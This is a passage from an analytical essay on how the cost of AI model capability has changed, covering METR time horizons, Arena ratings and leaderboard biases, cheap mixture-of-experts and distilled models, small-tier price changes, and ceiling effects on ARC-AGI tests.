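The $3 example has e = 0.5. GPT-5's figures in Ord's chart imply an e of about 0.3, which would lengthen METR's current doubling time from 3.6 months to about five on a fixed budget. That is still clearly faster than METR's old seven-month trend, but at e = 0.5 progress would be no faster. The old trend didn't hold spending fixed either, though. If record runs were already getting more expensive, as the growth in model size and token use suggests, the old doubling time on a fixed budget was longer than seven months. Some acceleration on a fixed budget is therefore likely,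 but its size is uncertain.

The equation also assumes that a new model helps equally at every budget. In a note on ways to measure agents, METR sees some reason to think that new models matter most at high spending, because they achieve results that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. If so, the horizon for a few cents grows more slowly than the horizon for $100. The summer's results on SWE-bench Verified suggest the opposite. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 10 cents a task and solved all 42 tasks that take a person one to four hours, though it may have trained on the answers.

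The reply does vary the dollar limit for GPT-5, whose horizon rose from about 30 seconds to about 3.5 hours as the limit increased. METR publishes its raw data, so it should be possible to repeat this for every model and see how fast the best horizon grew at limits of $1, $10 and $100. According to METR's note, the UK's AI Security Institute uses a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the institute's success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

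### How long a high record cost lasts

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI wrote a separate reply in February 2026, mainly to another essay by Ord, which argues that the burden of expensive runs will persist. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published for its o1 model. Using 100 times more computation to answer questions raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is about half as steep, training would need 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from answering with 100 times more. If that pattern holds, further progress will depend heavily on longer runs, and customers pay for each run.

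Denain finds the evidence for this thin because it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. Training methods have also improved since o1. In one later study at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one.

Denain also objects that the cost of record performance is temporary. All the models in Ord's METR analysis were among the best when they came out, so the analysis can't show how cheap the same ability became later. For example, Denain notes that the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath fell to about a third in eight months of 2025. o4-mini needed high reasoning effort to reach that score, while GPT-5.2 reached it at low effort.

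At Denain's estimate of a five- to tenfold fall in cost each year, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. He thinks the decline might slow, because a model below a certain size may be unable to act as a capable agent however well a company trains it. Small models distilled from larger ones also seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, which would make the fall in cost look faster than it is. FrontierMath tests mathematics, so costs on METR's software tasks may have fallen at a different rate.

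Ord commented on drafts of both replies, though neither author reports his response. His essay on METR's costs had already accepted part of Denain's point, that there would be a delay before each new horizon became affordable. He and Denain disagree about how serious that delay is. At Denain's rates of decline, even o3's $350 an hour would fall to the human rate of $120 in six to eight months.

Ord also expected the delay to keep growing, which would require the hourly cost of new records to keep rising. If that cost doubled each year while the cost of a given capability fell sevenfold, the delay would grow by about four months a year. If the hourly cost instead stays near 3% of human cost, as the LessWrong analysis found, models are already cheaper than human work when they first reach a new horizon.

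## Preference arenas: human votes plotted against model price

METR and most of the other testers score models against a known answer or an automatic check. Everyday chat has no answer key, so the website Arena asks people which of two answers they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. It still rates the first version of GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, so readers can compare it with the cheap models of 2026 on the same scale.

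### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then names the models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count toward the ranking. By 22 November 2026, Arena had 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

A simple count of wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every model one strength and finds the set of strengths that best explains all the votes. Leaving ties aside, a model rated d points above its opponent wins with this probability:

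chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of the votes between them, a 100-point lead 64% and a 400-point lead 91%. Only differences between ratings matter. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the choice of scale purely cosmetic in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*; the scale puts the numbers in the same range as chess ratings.

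Ratings suit the study of acceleration because they have no maximum. They already measure win rate on a logit scale (174 points make one logit), so they need no further transformation to spread out the top scores.

### Price on the other axis

Arena and hobbyists both publish plots of rating against price. Most use token price, which doesn't account for how much a model writes. Providers post token prices for nearly every model, whereas calculating cost per task requires a record of the tokens in each conversation. Arena now plots the median cost per task, but it lacks the data for 315 of its 427 models, including almost all those released before 2026.

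Whether the price axis shows price per token or cost per task can matter a lot. In a table from 18 November, Arena (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at the same $40 per million tokens and almost the same rating, but the median task cost 14 cents with Fable 5 and 46 cents with Fable 5.1.

Charts can show different token prices for the same model because they weight input and output prices differently. dodiesworld's *The LLM Pareto Frontier* averages three parts input price with one part output price. Arena's figures fit the reverse, one part input to three parts output, which is plausible for chat, where a short question often gets a long answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, costs $1.50 per million tokens on the first mix and $3 on the second.

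On 22 November, the frontier by cost per task was very flat. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 at 5 cents, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520 at 3 cents and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1498 at about 1 cent. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Arena puts at a hundredth of the price, scored 1436. By the formula, it would still win 37% of votes against Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, was far from this frontier with 1502 at 24 cents, and OpenAI had no model in the top 15.

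### The frontier since 2023

Released models seldom change, so today's ratings can be plotted at the models' release dates, as in dodiesworld's chart. The table uses ratings from 22 November 2026 and Arena's price mix, which gives output prices more weight than input prices. Where Arena's page gives a rank but no rating, the figure is an estimate based on the ratings of models ranked nearby.

| Date | Highest-rated model | Best under 25 cents per million tokens | Cheapest at GPT-4's rating or above |
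|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4, 1280 to 1305 | – | GPT-4, $52.50 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, about 1390 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, about 1310 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, $0.24 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1503 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 1436 | Gemma 3 4B, $0.07 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | GLM-5.3-Flash, 1476 | Granite 4.1 8B, $0.09 |

The first two rows use OpenAI's and Google's list prices at the time. The cheap models' prices in the May row come from a coding leaderboard by Arena (2026), and those in the last row from a price chart that Arena published around September. The early rows are the least certain, because some host may have sold a better open-weight model for less.

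The price of a model that matches GPT-4's rating fell more than 200-fold in the first 18 months, but only about threefold in the next two years. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall more slowly the longer ago a score level was first reached. The slight price rise in 2026 probably happened only because hosts changed what they charge for Gemma.

The token price of the top model also fell, from $52.50 for GPT-4 to $20 for Opus 4.6 and $8 for Gemini 4 Carbon. On most other leaderboards, the record became more expensive. Part of the difference is that the arena chart uses token price instead of cost per task. But Carbon also costs about a third as much per task as Fable 5, which led the price chart in September, so the latest record was cheaper by that measure too.

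A budget limit can hide or exaggerate progress if it falls just below or above a popular price. In September, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 21 cents. With a limit of 20 cents, the best model was still Qwen3-30B, from July 2025, which scored 93 points lower.

### What the ratings miss

A rating measures a model's standing relative to the others, as judged by whoever voted on the prompts they wrote, so it can change even when the model doesn't. Between September and November, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from 1500 to 1493 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 1493 to 1498. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records larger changes in method. In May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests, which brought in longer and harder prompts.

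Easy prompts make differences between models look smaller. Suppose a strong model wins 90% of votes on the hardest fifth of prompts, while voters are evenly split on the rest. It wins 58% of votes overall, which gives it a lead of 56 rating points. On the hard prompts alone, its lead would be 382 points. Even if it won every vote on the hard prompts, its overall lead would grow only to 70 points. The best models can therefore have similar ratings even though the scale has no maximum, much as they can have similar scores on a test that does.

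In Arena's coding ratings in May, Opus 4.7 with reasoning led Google's small Gemma 3 12B by 246 points, enough to win 80% of votes between the two. Their overall ratings this autumn were about 160 points apart, enough to win 72%. Arena also ranks models on "expert" prompts alone, which it says separates them more sharply, but these make up only 5.5% of all prompts.

Voters also reward presentation, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated by how much in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, for the differences between two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. The length term is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so a 20-token gap counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The regression attributes part of each win to style and the rest to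 the model.

Of the style factors, length had the largest effect. With style controlled, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose, so raw votes had made at least some cheap models look closer to the frontier than they were. A plot of raw votes against token price favours wordy models because longer answers win votes and the price axis doesn't reflect the extra tokens.

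According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, the style-controlled ranking is now the default. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction has limits. A worked explanation may be both longer and better, and a regression on past votes can't fully separate the effect of length from that of quality.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's practices also favoured large companies. Its data covered about two million contests and 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

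The most serious charge concerned private testing, which let companies enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the ratings, and release only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs.

Picking the highest-rated of many versions of a model inflates the winner's rating, even if all the versions are equally good. The size of the effect depends on how widely their ratings vary. Singh and colleagues write in their summary that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, but in their main text they write that 20 versions add about 50. In a real trial, they entered the same model twice and got ratings of 1052 and 1069. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between.

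Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points with 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margin of error.

The best of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 lies 2.2 above. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions therefore implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while Arena's 11 points from 50 versions imply about 5. The smaller figure makes sense if the versions differ only by luck in the voting. Real candidates also differ in style and training, and new votes won't remove the gain from those differences. Arena regards that gain as a real improvement because the company has found a version that people prefer. That is fair if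 the goal is to please voters, but the version they like most out of 27 may not be the most capable.

Willison thought Arena's first public response avoided this point. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets any provider test several private versions, subject to capacity. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release. The new votes correct for a lucky score in private testing, but providers can still choose to release only the version that scored best.

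The second accusation was that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily share for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Arena says that it shows the best models more often for its users' sake, and that it reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the ratings.

More contests also give a company more examples of what voters ask and like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Arena countered that open models had received 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues listed fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, so their total for open models was 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

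Arena data may be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the result doesn't show the same gain among human voters, because an AI model judges ArenaHard.

These biases matter most near the top of the frontier. In November only 26 points separated first place from tenth, so a gain of 11 to 50 points could reorder the leaders. The gap of more than 200 points between Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite is too large for private testing to explain.

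### Routing prompts under a cost limit

A rating averages over all prompts, so it hides differences in what models are good at. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict a separate rating for each of 130 models on a given prompt. A router can then send each prompt to the model most likely to win.

Suppose two models cost 1 cent each. Against the same opponent, the first wins 60% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts, and the second does the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, each model wins 50% overall. A router that sends coding prompts to the first model and writing prompts to the second wins 60%, so its rating is 70 points higher at the same cost.

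Frick and colleagues set the probability of using each model to maximise the expected win rate while keeping the expected cost within a budget. This is a standard optimisation problem called a linear program. If the strongest model for a prompt is affordable, the router always uses it. Otherwise it may choose at random between a cheaper model and a more expensive one. In their test with seven models, the cost-limited router beat the frontier of single models. Without a cost limit, the router took first place on Arena in January 2025, 25 points above the best single model.

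Their formula applies the limit to each prompt separately, so money saved on an easy prompt can't be spent on a hard one. A shared budget could do better. Suppose a 1-cent model is as good as a 10-cent model on 80% of prompts. Sending only the other 20% to the 10-cent model costs an average of 2.8 cents per prompt, with no loss in quality compared with using the 10-cent model for everything. A random mixture with the same average cost would use the 10-cent model mostly on easy prompts.

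Real routers can't sort prompts perfectly, and conversations add a further cost because switching models affects how much cached text each can reuse. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) accounts for this effect when testing routers on 3,996 recorded conversations. Still, routing has become an ordinary product, and Arena made its own router, Max, the default for direct chat in May 2026. A chart of single models therefore understates what a buyer can get for a given budget.

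### Whether the ratings rose faster

The top rating's rise has sped up modestly at most. GPT-4o, from May 2024, now rates about 1350, 45 to 70 points above GPT-4, which came out 14 months earlier. That is a gain of three to five points a month. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, added about 40 points that September, and the record has since risen 137 points in 26 months, or about five a month. This resembles the jump and steeper trend that Epoch AI found, but Epoch's index rose more than twice as fast after the jump as before it. The top rating's pace increased by about two thirds at most, and may not have increased at all.

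Among models priced below 25 cents per million tokens, the best rating rose about six points a month from September 2024 to May 2026 and nearly seven a month from then to November, so the pace was essentially unchanged. Cheap models narrowed the gap over the whole period: their best rating rose about 166 points, compared with 137 for the best rating at any price. No early model at this price is a good baseline for testing whether the pace changed when reasoning models arrived.

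Steady ratings don't rule out faster progress on harder work, because a speed-up confined to that work would hardly show in these votes at any model price. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that votes measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, rather than performance on long, consequential tasks. Anthropic's Fable models support that view. Versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are within two points of each other on Arena, although each new version scored clearly higher than the last on the tests Artificial Analysis ran.

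## Small, distilled and mixture-of-experts models at the cheap end

Cheap models gained on the leaders in Arena's ratings, on SWE-bench Verified and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Their low cost comes partly from engineering that makes them permanently cheaper to run, and partly from pricing decisions that companies can quickly reverse, as several did in 2026.

### Total and active parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers set during training. To process one token, a computer performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each parameter in use. The parameters also have to stay in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so halving the number of parameters halves both the computation and the memory.

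A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The memory it needs depends on its total number of parameters, while the computation depends on the number active for each token.

DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash, its small model from September 2026, has 552 billion parameters, of which only 8 billion are active for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. The table compares it with two hypothetical dense models, at one byte per parameter.

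| | V4.1 Flash | Dense, 16 billion | Dense, 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to read a token | 16 billion | 32 billion | 1,104 billion |
| Operations to write a token | 32 billion | 32 billion | 1,104 billion |
| Memory for the parameters | 552 GB | 16 GB | 552 GB |

V4.1 Flash needs no more computation than the small dense model, but it needs at least seven 80 GB GPUs, while the small model fits on one.

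A company can spread the cost of that memory across many customers, while someone running the model at home has to buy all of it alone. A GPU has to fetch parameters from memory before using them, and one fetch can serve many customers' tokens at once. But each expert handles only a few percent of the tokens, so the operator needs very roughly 30 times as much simultaneous traffic to keep the experts as busy as a dense model's parameters.

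The count of active parameters doesn't capture the computation needed for attention, the step that relates each new token to the earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. To avoid repeating work, servers store some numbers for every earlier token in a KV cache, which customers pay for through the price of cached input. DeepSeek's V4 models merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, and some layers then look up only a selection of the merged entries.

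According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Flash needs 10% of the computation per token and 7% of the cache memory that the older V3.2 needs when the text is a million tokens long. The larger V4 Pro needs only 27% of V3.2's computation per token despite having more active parameters, so much of the saving at that length must come from attention.

V4.1 Flash's cache uses a quarter as much GPU memory as the previous generation's. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists cached input at $0.003 per million tokens outside peak hours, a fiftieth of the price of fresh input. For agents, which mostly reread old text, this discount can matter more than the price of output.

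### Precision, distillation and shorter answers

Storing each parameter with fewer bits saves memory. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking both have a trillion parameters, but the first took up 1.03 terabytes and the second 594 gigabytes. Willison (2026) attributes the difference to the newer model's 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek also uses 4 bits for most of V4's experts, and it simulated the rounding during training so that the model would lose less accuracy. Current GPUs compute with these 4-bit numbers no faster than with 8-bit ones, but DeepSeek expects that future hardware could make the computation up to a third more efficient.

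Distillation doesn't make a token cheaper. It raises the score that a model of a given size can reach, by training the model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used a variant for V4. It first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and then trained a single student to imitate them all. The student writes its own answers, and training reduces the gap between its probabilities for each next token, q, and the teacher's, p:

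gap = sum over possible tokens of q × ln(q ÷ p)

If the student gives a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 1%, that token adds 1.96 to the gap. If the probabilities are swapped, the token's contribution is close to zero. Training therefore mostly removes the student's own mistakes and puts less pressure on it to reproduce everything the teacher might write, which suits a model with less capacity.

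Better training alone can raise a cheap model's scores. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes how a new round of fine-tuning in July 2026, with no change to the architecture, lifted V4 Flash past the preview of the much larger V4 Pro on independent tests.

A model can also become cheaper to run by generating fewer tokens. Google's September 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used half as many output tokens as its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index. Small models don't always use fewer tokens, though. V4 Flash needs a larger thinking budget to match V4 Pro on reasoning tasks, which offsets some of the savings from its lower price per token.

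### Who held the cheap end in 2025

Gundlach and colleagues used price regressions to estimate that costs on GPQA Diamond fall about fivefold a year. They also mapped the test's frontier as of November 2025. Open-weight models made up most of its low- and middle-cost parts, and closed models made up most of the top.

Among the open-weight models, dense ones were the best value at the lowest costs, but their scores levelled off at around 60% of questions correct. Mixture-of-experts models made up most of the frontier above that. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an expert needs a minimum size to be useful, so splitting an already small model into experts doesn't help. Routing tokens and balancing the load between experts also add overhead, which matters more for a small model.

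They don't conclude that the mixture-of-experts design caused the higher scores. The models that use it were often newer, and their makers may have had better data and training methods. Testing for causation would require training dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same data with the same budget. The levelling-off might only mean that companies had stopped building large dense models.

A later release supports this caution. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Its name suggests that it is a dense model, because Alibaba usually includes the number of active parameters in the names of its mixture-of-experts models. If so, it needs about twice as much computation per token as V4 Flash. But at 4 bits its parameters would take up about 14 GB, small enough for a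 good consumer graphics card, while those of V4 Flash take up 167 GB.

### A test of teaching knowledge

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found a similar frontier in pedagogy, a field that few companies are likely to train for. They tested 97 models on 899 multiple-choice questions from Chilean exams for teachers, translated into English. The questions cover topics such as assessing pupils and managing a classroom. A rough estimate from past exam results is that trainee teachers would score about 50%.

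In June 2025 the frontier ran from Llama 3.2 1B through LFM-7B, Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama and Qwen models are open-weight. Qwen 3 32B scored 82.4%, while a 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the same family scored 80.7%. The difference could be chance, but the larger model's extra memory clearly did little to improve its score on this test.

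In April 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 76% at $15 per million input tokens. Fourteen months later Qwen 3 8B scored 73.5% at $0.035, less than 1/400 of the price. The small gap in scores is more impressive because small models tend to be weakest on factual knowledge, which they have less room to store.

The ratio uses input prices only. That is fair if the models answer with a single letter, as instructed, but reasoning would add to the cost. Suppose a question takes 500 input tokens, the cheaper model reasons for 1,000 tokens, and output costs four times as much as input. The question then costs nine times as much as the input alone, and the 400-fold fall shrinks to less than 50-fold.

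The study also reports the best score available at 10 cents per million tokens, which rose from 50% in April 2024 to 70% in November and 82% in June 2025. The gains over the two seven-month periods were 0.85 and 0.67 logits. Cheap models were improving fast on this test, but there is no sign that their progress was speeding up, even though the second period began after the first reasoning models came out.

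### Closed models return to the cheap end

In 2026 the large American companies began to compete with the open-weight models on cost. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on 7 October at a tenth of the price of Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*). Meta followed with Muse Ember, which Artificial Analysis lists as proprietary (*Meta*).

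By mid-November, every model on the Artificial Analysis index's frontier came from these three companies, and the Chinese open-weight models had lost their place at its cheap end. They kept that place on other leaderboards. On Arena, the best model under 25 cents per million tokens was still open-weight, and V4 Flash was the cheapest strong model on SWE-bench Verified in September.

Haiku's low price depends on the length of the prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and five times as much for longer prompts. Without caching, a 90,000-token prompt costs 0.9 cents and a 110,000-token prompt costs 5.5 cents. An agent that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 a turn would cross the limit on turn 49. Haiku can therefore look much cheaper on tests of short questions than on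 tests of long agent tasks.

DeepSeek was confident enough in V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, to plan to replace its flagship, V4 Pro, with it. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported that the company would send all V4 Pro requests to Flash from 14 September. According to Yotta Labs, DeepSeek later backed away from the plan.

### Price rises in the small tiers

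Small models have also sometimes become more expensive. In November 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Haiku at four times the price of Claude 3 Haiku, citing the new model's greater intelligence, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic's New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.4 mini and nano* reports that OpenAI's small models became two to four times as expensive in March 2026. In June, Willison (2026) recorded a still higher launch price for GPT-5.6 Luna.

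Google tripled the token price of its Flash tier with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the new model also used more tokens. Willison reports in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that running the Artificial Analysis index cost $1,552 with the new model, compared with $278 for Gemini 3 Flash and $892 for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash, a model that was already on sale. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that on 16 August the output price would rise from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak hours and half that at other times. DeepSeek said it wanted to use its resources more reasonably. *DeepSeek is switching to peak/off-peak billing* (APIYI, 2026) lists seven peak hours a day.

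The table gives prices per million tokens for fresh input and output, with DeepSeek's at peak rates after the August increase.

| Company | Before | After the rise | After a later cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 nano, $0.05 / $0.40 | GPT-5.6 Luna, $1 / $6 | GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.20 / $1.20 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, $0.25 / $1.25 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1 / $5 | Claude Haiku 5.5, $0.10 / $0.50 |
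| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, $0.50 / $3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, $1.50 / $9 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, $0.75 (input only) |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash, $0.14 / $0.28 | V4 Flash, $0.44 / $1.32 | V4.1 Flash, $0.30 / $1.20 |

Only Anthropic's token prices ended lower than they started. The later models are much better, so the cost of reaching a fixed score could still fall even as small-tier prices rose.

### What a price rise does to the frontier

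A more expensive successor doesn't make the frontier worse if the company keeps selling the old model. Willison noted, for example, that Claude 3 Haiku was still available at its original price when Haiku 4.5 came out. But the best score available at the old price stops rising until another cheap model appears.

This may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score for 5 cents a task stayed at 60.8% until March 2026 and then jumped to 93.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna, at 4 cents. If that figure reflects the price after July's cut, the same run would have cost about 20 cents at launch, which is over the budget. The best score without Luna would have been at least 88.8%, from DeepSeek V4 Flash. In that case, the price cut exaggerated the speed-up at this budget, but most of the speed-up would remain without it.

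When a company raises the price of an existing model, the frontier can move toward higher cost. V4 Flash cost about 3 cents a task on the Artificial Analysis index when the July version came out. DeepSeek raised the price on its own service 16 days later. If the total cost per task rose in proportion to the output price, it became about 7 cents off-peak and 14 cents at peak.

Luna, a rival model, had scored one point higher than V4 Flash in July at 21 cents a task, apparently at its launch price. After an 80% price cut, it would cost about 4 cents a task, so the lowest cost of a score of 50 would have risen by only about a cent.

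Other hosts also sell V4 Flash, because its weights are public. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists prices per million tokens of $0.09 for fresh input, $0.02 for cached input and $0.18 for output. These undercut DeepSeek's August prices on fresh input and output but not on cached input. For an agent that reads a million tokens, 95% of them from the cache, and writes 10,000, the total is 2.5 cents at Doubleword's prices, compared with 2.4 cents off-peak and 4.9 cents at peak at DeepSeek's August prices. Competition between hosts could therefore keep the frontier from shifting to higher costs at peak hours. It also protects buyers when a developer withdraws a model. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash from its own service in September, but other hosts could go on selling it.

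Published price histories can omit such rises. Gundlach and colleagues removed price increases from their data because most occurred when cheap hosts stopped offering old models. That makes sense for measuring technical progress, but the same method would exclude DeepSeek's August increase, which affected a current model.

### Whether the low prices reflect low costs

Outside hosts' prices offer a rough check on whether an open-weight model's developer is subsidising it. Doubleword charges less for V4 Flash's fresh input and output than DeepSeek did before August, and it has less reason than DeepSeek to promote the model at a loss. So DeepSeek's original price was probably not far below the cost of running the model. The later increase looks more like a response to limited capacity, although DeepSeek was also raising money and preparing to go public.

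No outside host can sell Luna, Haiku 5.5 or Muse Ember independently, so their costs are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the company's July price cuts to efficiency gains. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped balance the load between machines and remove unnecessary work from the model's calculations. But OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and the mid-sized Terra's by only 20%. The same improvements should have helped both models, so much of Luna's cut probably came out of OpenAI's margin.

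Some list prices are announced as temporary. Google lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.75 per million input tokens only through December. A frontier drawn from such prices shows what customers pay today, but they may pay more for the same model next year.

### Whether the scores carry over to new work

Distillation gives some reason to doubt cheap models' scores. A student model learns to match its teacher on prompts its developers chose, which may resemble public tests. Its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks is less certain, and a smaller model has less spare capacity to handle them. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI has made a similar point about small distilled models, and Microsoft's Phi 4 did much better on science questions than in Chatbot Arena's votes.

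DeepSeek's own evaluation found that V4 Flash matched V4 Pro on several agent tests but fell behind on the most difficult tasks. Morph's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* reports that V4.1 Flash improved on V4 Flash by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 11 on NL2Repo in DeepSeek's measurements, but by only 5 on the independent Artificial Analysis index. The tests use different scales, so these gains can be compared only loosely. V4.1 Flash used only 4% more output tokens to achieve its gain on the index.

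Terminal-Bench offers a stronger comparison because it has scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on both the old version and the harder new one. Fable's lead grew from 0.5 logits on the old version to 1.1 on the new one, so the wider gap isn't just an effect of the percentage scale. Luna may have benefited more from training on tasks like the old ones, or small models' performance may drop more as tasks get harder.

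Cheap models have still made some progress on tests they can't have seen, such as the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3.

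## How test ceilings change the shape of the frontier

Cheap models are far behind the leaders on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, but they have nearly caught up on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Part of that contrast arises because scores can't go above 100% or below zero, so the strongest models score close together on an easy test and the weakest score close together on a very hard one.

### Ties at the top and at the bottom

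Suppose three models cost 10 cents, $1 and $10 per task. On a moderately difficult test they score 70%, 85% and 95%, and all three are on the frontier. On an easy test all three get the maximum score, so the 10-cent model dominates the other two and the frontier shrinks to a single point. Better versions of the expensive models won't change this frontier, but a good 5-cent model will. Anyone who looks only at this test will conclude that the best models have stopped improving while cheap models catch up.

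ARC-AGI-1 is close to its ceiling. Ten entries on ARC Prize's results list score exactly 98.5%, from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. At most one of them can be on the frontier, unless some cost exactly the same. Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash ties with GPT-6.2 on this test, but it is 6.6 points behind on ARC-AGI-2 and 65 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. The benefit of extra reasoning disappears too. Raising Claude Opus 5 from high to maximum effort added 2.1 points on ARC-AGI-2 but nothing on ARC-AGI-1, where it scored 97.5% at both settings.

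A very hard test has the opposite effect, called a floor effect. In mid-2025, all eleven systems that ARC Prize listed for ARC-AGI-2 scored below 9%. Six formed a frontier from Llama 4 Maverick (0.0% for 1.2 cents) to Claude Opus 4 (8.6% for $1.93). The two ends differed 160-fold in cost but by only about ten tasks out of 120. Grok 3 Mini had scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and Llama 4 Maverick 4.4%, but on ARC-AGI-2 they were less than half a percentage point apart. Cheap models can improve a lot before their scores on such a test rise noticeably.

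When a test is new, usually only the leading models seem to improve on it, and later only the cheap models do.

### Two models on three tests

Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.2 have scores on all three generations.

| Test | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.2 | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 89.0% | 98.5% | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 61.3% | 95.8% | 34.5 | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3, as listed | 2.8% | 100% | 97.2 | infinite |
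| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | at most 2.8% | 70.3% | at least 67.5 | at least 4.4 |

On the first two tests, ARC Prize gives every model the puzzle and collects an answer, with no harness or tools, so those rows are comparable. The ARC-AGI-3 rows may not be, because the scores may come from different harnesses. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness. The results list shows the higher figure and doesn't label Haiku's harness. If the list also shows the higher of Haiku's results, Haiku's standard score can't be above 2.8%, which gives the limits in the last row.

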